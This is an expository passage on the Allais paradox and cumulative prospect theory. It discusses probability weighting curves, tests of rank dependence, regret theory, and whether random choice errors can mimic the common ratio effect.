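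The value function is more likely to be the problem. Tversky and Kahneman estimated it from prizes of at most $400, and Allais's top prize is 12,500 times as large. With the weighting curve unchanged, Allais's pattern requires an exponent between about 0.03 and 0.24. But the riskier choice in Problem 2 requires an exponent of at least 0.38, so no single power function can produce both versions of the paradox with this curve. The difference in currency does not matter, because under a power function only the ratio between the prizes affects the choice.

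More generally, Neilson and Stowe (2002), in *A Further Examination of Cumulative Prospect Theory Parameterizations*, found that none of the fitted versions they examined could account for both Allais behaviour and gambling on unlikely gains. If we lower the exponent to 0.24, the highest value that works for Allais's prizes, the model gives a 5% chance of $100 a value of about two cents, whereas the median student in 1992 valued it at $14. Neilson and Stowe concluded that the proposed functions were unsuitable for general use in applied work.

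How much this counts against the theory depends on whether the theory includes the 1992 estimates. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, object to the common practice of testing only the median estimates and then rejecting cumulative prospect theory as a whole. Someone who maximises expected utility also fits the theory, as the special case in which w(p) = p, but may disagree with the median estimates on every choice in a test. By this reasoning, choices in Allais's problem, where the prizes are in millions, refute the 1992 estimates for sums that large but not the rank-dependent rule. However, the theory predicts much less if its functions can be changed for each set of prizes.

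### Measuring the curve without a value function

The tests above depend on a guess about v. Wu and Gonzalez (1998), in *Common Consequence Conditions in Decision Making under Risk*, describe a way to avoid it, which they had introduced in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (1996). They asked a series of questions, which they call a ladder, that differ only in a common consequence. In one ladder, 105 people chose between these options:

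- a safer option, a 7% chance of $200;
- a riskier option, a 5% chance of $240.

Further questions added the same chance of $200 to both options. At first, 38% of respondents chose the riskier option. This share rose to 65% when the added chance was 30%, but was 39% when it was 90%. An expected-utility maximiser would choose the same option every time.

If s is the added chance, a person who follows the rank-dependent rule takes the riskier option when

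w(0.05)[v(240) − v(200)] > [w(0.07 + s) − w(0.05 + s)] v(200).

Only the difference in square brackets on the right changes as s grows. It is the weight of the two percentage points that the riskier option gives up, which run from 5% to 7% in the first question, from 35% to 37% in the second and from 95% to 97% in the third. People gambled most in the second question, so the two points must weigh least there. The curve is therefore an inverse S, steeper near both ends than in the middle. This follows whatever the value function, and without any of the options being a sure thing.

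A second ladder reverses the roles. The riskier option raises the chance of the top prize, $280, by three points and lowers the chance of winning anything from 97% to 93%. The more weight people give those three points, the more often they should take the riskier option. When the three points raised the chance of $280 from zero to 3%, 51% of respondents took the riskier option. The share fell to 15% when the chance rose from 30% to 33%, and recovered to 32% when it rose from 90% to 93%. Each question had only 58 or 59 respondents, but the pattern is the mirror image of the first ladder, as an inverse S implies.

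In the 1996 experiments, the curve flattened up to about 40% and steepened beyond it. Wu and Gonzalez found only one earlier test of common consequences that did not fit their account, by Starmer in 1992. However, their method treats the proportion of a group that gambles as a measure of how strongly its typical member is tempted to gamble. The first ladder also provides little evidence about ranks, because the 1979 rule with an inverse-S curve can produce the same rise and fall.

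A much larger experiment is harder to reconcile with the 1992 formula. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 people online how large the bigger prize would have to be to make two options equally attractive. They used 20 combinations of probabilities, many far from the usual ones. For any g between 0.279 and 1, the formula implies a common consequence effect at every combination, whatever the value function. The researchers found a small effect when the two chances of winning in the choice without a sure option were close together, as Allais's 10% and 11% are. When the chances were far apart, the effect reversed, and people were on average more willing to gamble when the alternative was a sure sum.

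Suppose the chances in that choice are 5% and 10%. The 1992 curve gives a weight of 0.207 to the last five points before certainty and only 0.055 to the five points between 5% and 10%. Under the rank-dependent rule, a reversal would mean that the lower five points weigh more than the last five. Earlier researchers had little chance to notice reversals, since 34 of the 81 previous experiments that McGranaghan and colleagues reanalysed used Allais's own probabilities. The usual violation was on average 17 percentage points more common than its reverse in those 34 experiments, but slightly less common in the other 47.

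## Where explanations conflict: ranks, regret and random choice

### Do weights depend on rank?

Decision weights can produce the Allais choices whether they are set separately for each outcome or depend on the outcomes' ranks, so those choices cannot show whether ranks matter. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested rank dependence directly with three-outcome prospects.

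In one of Bernheim and Sprenger's tasks, a prospect pays $24 with probability 30%, $18 with probability 30% and a third amount, X, with probability 40%. If the $24 rises to $29, the $18 must fall for a person to find the new prospect exactly as good as the old one. They call the size of this fall the *equalizing reduction*. It should be larger the more weight the person gives the $24 relative to the $18.

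Under expected utility or the basic 1979 rule, X adds the same amount to both prospects, so changing X should not affect the reduction. Under the rank-dependent rule, the reduction should stay the same only while the order of the outcomes does. If X is $22, the $24 is the best outcome and its weight is w(0.30), which is 0.318 on the 1992 curve. If X is $31, the $24 comes second and its weight is w(0.70) − w(0.40), or 0.164. The $18 is the worst outcome in both cases and keeps its weight, so raising X from $22 to $31 should roughly halve the reduction.

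Bernheim and Sprenger used three sets of probabilities, for which a standard calibration implied that the weights would fall by 22% to 46%. They found changes of between −3% and +3%, and their estimates rule out changes of more than 7% with 95% confidence.

Weights would also ignore rank if w were a straight line, but the same tasks provide evidence against this. When the researchers varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the answers implied that w is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. For the rank-dependent rule to explain the unchanged reductions, w would need the same slope in both ranges. People seemed to weight probabilities nonlinearly and ignore rank, as the 1979 rule implies.

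Another of their experiments went against the 1979 rule. The researchers asked participants what sure amount was as good as a given prospect, then split one of the prospect's prizes into two slightly different prizes, each with half the original probability. The valuation dropped, but under the 1979 rule it should have risen sharply, because the weights of two small probabilities add up to more than the weight of their sum. Under the rank-dependent rule, such a slight difference between the prizes should have made almost no difference to the valuation.

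Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities separately but also dislike prospects with more outcomes, because these are harder to understand. They treat the certainty effect as a special case of this dislike, since a sure sum is the simplest prospect. This would help explain the appeal of Allais's sure million, but not the reversal in Problems 7 and 8, where every option has two outcomes.

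### The objections and the replication

Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu replied within months in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (2020). They argue that the tasks measured shortcuts instead of preferences. Each participant in the main experiment answered 980 questions, mostly about nearly identical prospects, and a careful answer could gain them little more than a 30% chance of an extra $4. X appeared in both options, always in the left-hand column, and anyone who ignored it would show no effect of rank, whatever their preferences. In 1997 Weber and Kirsner had asked people to price such prospects one at a time, which makes this shortcut harder to use, and found rank dependence. Abdellaoui and colleagues add that most studies find people like a prospect better when it has more separate gains, which is the opposite of an aversion to complexity.

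They also object that Bernheim and Sprenger used the basic 1979 rule, not the special one that treats the smallest gain as already secured. The objection is fair but does not affect the main test. Under the special rule, the weights on the $24 and the $18 are w(0.30) and 1 − w(0.40) − w(0.30), and neither changes when X rises above $24.

Bernheim and Sprenger had anticipated the point about cancelling. In a second experiment they raised X and lowered both other outcomes, which left nothing to cancel, and still found no rank dependence. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, then repeated the main test online with 697 people in seven conditions. Participants saw the probabilities as pictures and drew from each distribution 18 times to become familiar with it. The condition closest to the original had 585 component choices, while the other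 six had nine decisions each. Five conditions multiplied the outcomes by four or sixteen. In some tasks X differed by $1 between the two options, so they had no outcome in common.

The table shows the average reduction in the original experiment and in the first condition of the replication, which used the same $24, $18 and $5 increase. The predictions use the 1992 estimates.

| Rank of X | Predicted reduction | Found in 2020 | Found in the replication |
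|---|---|---|---|
| Best | $1.67 | $4.34 | $4.35 |
| Middle | $3.22 | $4.32 | $4.27 |
| Worst | $9.40 | not in the main test | $4.25 |

Averaged over all seven conditions, the reduction changed by 3% or less as X changed rank. It changed more in two of the conditions. With outcomes four times as large and a $20 increase, the reduction was about 15% larger when X was the best outcome, although the theory predicts a smaller one. With hypothetical outcomes sixteen times as large, the reduction grew by nearly a fifth when X became the worst outcome. The theory does predict an increase there, but the 1992 estimates imply that the reduction should almost triple.

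Fatigue and cancelling now look like poor explanations, because participants did respond to the $1 difference in X. The objection that the sums were too small is stronger, because only one condition combined real payment with an increase above $5, and it paid one participant in twenty. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) cites a 2007 experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg in which the increase was at least €20. Its main findings supported rank dependence, although some weights changed when ranks did not. Bernheim and Sprenger published a reply in 2023, which Wakker (2024) rejected as full of fallacies and miscitations.

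Wakker acknowledges that some studies, including Gonzalez and Wu's from 2022, suggest that separate weights may fit students' choices as well as cumulative prospect theory does if the lotteries have no more than about four outcomes. With many outcomes, separate weights produce absurd valuations, as in the lottery with nineteen prizes. None of the Allais options has more than three outcomes, so the best reason for ranking outcomes comes from problems quite unlike Allais's.

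### Regret and the outcome that might have been

Models with separate or rank-dependent weights both assume that people value each option on its own. Regret theory drops this assumption and uses probabilities as they are. Bell proposed it in 1982, as did Loomes and Sugden in another paper that year. In this theory, a person's satisfaction depends on what they receive and on what the other option would have paid.

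Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply a function of Bell's to Problems 3 and 4. If a person receives y and would have received z from the other option, the utility is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)), with λ above 0.

The function adds at most 1 for doing better than the other option and applies a penalty for doing worse that grows faster and faster with the amount missed. If λ is at least 0.003 and the two options are independent lotteries, the function produces both majority choices.

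In Problem 3, someone who gambles has a 20% chance of ending up with nothing when they could have had 3,000 for sure, which makes the sure sum attractive. In Problem 4, with independent draws, there is a 20% chance that only the safer option wins and a 15% chance that only the riskier one does. The first case is more likely, but in the second the person who played safe misses 4,000, which at λ = 0.003 causes about twenty times as much regret as missing 3,000. The riskier option therefore becomes the better protection against regret. Regret can produce the pattern with these numbers, but they are hard to take as a measurement, because missing 4,000 lowers utility by about 163,000 units in a function that otherwise values 4,000 at 4,000.

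The result also depends on using a separate draw for each option. Suppose instead that one draw settles both options in Problem 4, and every ticket that wins 4,000 for the riskier option wins 3,000 for the safer one. Then both options win 20% of the time, the safer one alone wins 5% of the time, and neither wins 75% of the time. The first two chances are a quarter of those in Problem 3, and when neither option wins there is nothing to regret. Every advantage and regret shrinks by the same factor, so the preference cannot reverse.

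Tversky and Kahneman used this weakness in 1992 to test the theory. At a workshop, they offered 156 money managers prospects that depended on the difference between that day's closing value of the Dow-Jones index and the next day's:

| Option | Below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| First choice, riskier | $25,000 | nothing | $75,000 | 32% |
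| Second choice, safer | nothing | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | nothing | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each choice, both options pay the same if the difference is below 30, so neither can cause regret in that case. The rest of the table is the same for both choices. Regret theory therefore predicts no reversal, but 53% of the managers took the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Tversky and Kahneman repeated the test on 98 Stanford students, with prizes of $10 and $30 that depended on a football score. One student in ten played a choice for real, and 46% of the students showed the same reversal.

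These experiments show that the reversal can occur without regret, but they do not rule out that regret contributes to it, because Tversky and Kahneman had no comparison group whose two options depended on separate events. Tversky and Kahneman also did not state any probabilities, so differing views about the index or the match may have added to the noise.

Koch and colleagues defend a broader version of the idea, arguing that the Allais choices break the independence axiom only if an outcome is defined as just the money received. They redefine an outcome to include which option the person chose and what the other would have paid. When the options' payoffs are drawn independently, the two options in Problem 4 are no longer the options of Problem 3 mixed with one shared third prospect. The axiom then no longer connects the two problems, and a person can make both majority choices without violating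 it.

The argument is sound, but it works by making the axiom rule out fewer choices, and it cannot explain the Dow-Jones result. With one utility function for both choices, the money managers' pattern would require people to favour one of the options even when both paid the same amount, which Bell's function does not allow.

Regret can also lead to circular choices. Consider three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: 2, 4 or 9; 1, 6 or 8; and 3, 5 or 7. With independent draws, the first beats the second five times in nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Someone who cared only about doing better than the alternative would therefore choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Koch and colleagues reply that these choices are consistent, because the three comparisons are different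 situations once the forgone prize counts as part of the outcome. But they also restate a theorem that limits this kind of explanation. If one utility function applies to every pair of lotteries, it rules out circular choices under every possible correlation between the lotteries only when the forgone outcome has no effect on choice. Such a theory must therefore allow some circular choices if it includes enough regret to explain the Allais paradox.

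### A preference or noise?

All these theories take the majority choices as evidence of what people prefer. But people often choose differently when they face the same problem twice. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this randomness can produce a pattern that looks like the common ratio effect.

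Suppose an expected-utility maximiser prefers the sure 3,000 in Problem 3, but a random error disturbs each comparison. In Problem 4 all the winning probabilities are a quarter as large, so the safer option's advantage in expected utility is also a quarter as large. Errors of the same size therefore overturn the preference more often. If the errors are normally distributed and the advantage in Problem 3 is one standard deviation, the person chooses the safer option 84% of the time in Problem 3 and 60% of the time in Problem 4. An experimenter who expected the same percentage in both problems would report a common ratio effect, even though the person's underlying preferences don't contain one. If the person preferred the riskier option, the same errors would produce the opposite effect.

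The 2024 experiment therefore used valuations as well as choices. For a prospect like the one in Problem 3, a participant would state the sure amount that is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. For Problem 4, they would state the prize that makes a 25% chance as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer twice, apart from error, whereas the 1992 estimates imply answers of about 2,270 and 3,530. The answers of 900 online participants showed no systematic difference of this kind. The same people's paired choices illustrated how noise could create the common ratio effect in people with no underlying preference for it. Later work by the same group did find small but significant common ratio preferences, according to a summary from Caltech.

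The economists Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid dispute the method in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. Whether noise imitates the effect depends on where it enters the choice. If a person's taste for money varies between occasions, but each choice maximises expected utility given their taste at the time, the safer option should be equally popular in both problems, even though the probabilities are scaled down in one. In that case, the traditional comparison is fair.

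They also argue that valuations can mislead. For example, a person whose utility is the square root of money gets an expected utility of 80 from an 80% chance of 10,000, the same as from a sure 6,400. If an error adds or subtracts 10 from that utility with equal probability, the person states 4,900 or 8,100, which averages 6,500. When the probabilities are divided by four, so that a 20% chance of 10,000 is matched with a 25% chance of the stated amount, the same error has four times the effect. The answers become 1,600 and 14,400, which average 8,000. The two averages differ even though the person has no common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with enough freedom in the errors and in the curvature of utility, expected utility theory can produce any pair of positive averages. Counting how many people give the higher answer in each task avoids this problem, but the count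 can mislead if the errors in the two tasks are related in certain ways.

This criticism weakens the 2024 result less than it first seems to, because the bias in the example creates a common ratio effect. To hide a real one, the errors would have to follow a different pattern, such as being much smaller when the probabilities are low.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to ask whether the majority reverses. In the example with normal errors, the share fell from 84% to 60%, and under that model it can never cross one half. Among Kahneman and Tversky's respondents it did, falling from 80% to 35%. Blavatskyy and colleagues surveyed 143 earlier experiments with 14,909 participants in all. They found a majority reversal in the expected direction in 41% of the experiments and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%.

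A group's majority can reverse even if no member's underlying preference does. Suppose 70% of people really prefer the safer option in both problems, but always choose it in Problem 3 and choose at random in Problem 4. The other 30% really prefer the riskier option, but choose the safer one by mistake a third of the time in Problem 3 and never in Problem 4. The safer option then gets 80% and 35%, as in Kahneman and Tversky's data. McGranaghan and colleagues point out that most published results fit expected utility theory if we allow errors this flexible. But the theory can easily pass such a lenient test even when it is false. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated 10,000 experiments on people who followed prospect theory, this test rejected expected utility in only 3 of them, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727. The example also seems contrived, because it needs one group to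 be unreliable only in Problem 4 and the other only in Problem 3.

### Why the choice of prizes matters

Reversals are rare in the 2024 choices partly because of the problems the researchers used. Someone who values the two gambles at 2,270 and 3,530, as the 1992 estimates imply, reverses only when the smaller prize lies between those amounts, as Kahneman and Tversky's 3,000 does. If the smaller prize were 2,000, the same person would choose the riskier option both times, and if it were 3,600, they would choose the safer option both times.

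Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how often prospect theory predicts a reversal. They took every pair of different whole-number prizes from 1 to 10, and let both the riskier option's probability and the factor that scales down both options' probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9. For a person with a moderately curved weighting function, only 383 of the 3,645 combinations, or 10.5%, produced the common ratio effect. In all of these, the sure prize was within 20% of the riskier option's average payout. Earlier experimenters had mostly chosen problems in this range, so their results show that the effect is easy to find there, but not that it is common across all gambles.

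The 10.5% is close to the 10% in the 2024 data, but none of the simulated combinations reversed in the opposite direction, whereas opposite reversals were as common as the expected ones in the 2024 choices. The argument also applies only to choices. A valuation measures each person's own point of indifference, so it should reveal a real common ratio preference even when the experimenter picks an unpromising prize.

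*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, examines whether choices and valuations measure the same thing. Noise can make the two methods disagree even when preferences are stable. The paper compares the methods in 323 earlier experiments and 424 from the 2024 and 2026 studies. In most of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when giving valuations, but in 80% to 90% of the experiments the difference was small enough to be consistent with stable preferences.

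A more sensitive test linked each person's choices to their own valuations and assumed normally distributed preferences and errors. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People tended to be more cautious in their choices than in their valuations when comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but there was no systematic difference in caution when both options were two-outcome gambles. A common ratio experiment has one comparison of each kind, so the same people would tend to show a larger common ratio effect in their choices than in their valuations. This may partly explain why the 2024 valuations did not show the effect that decades of choice experiments had reported.
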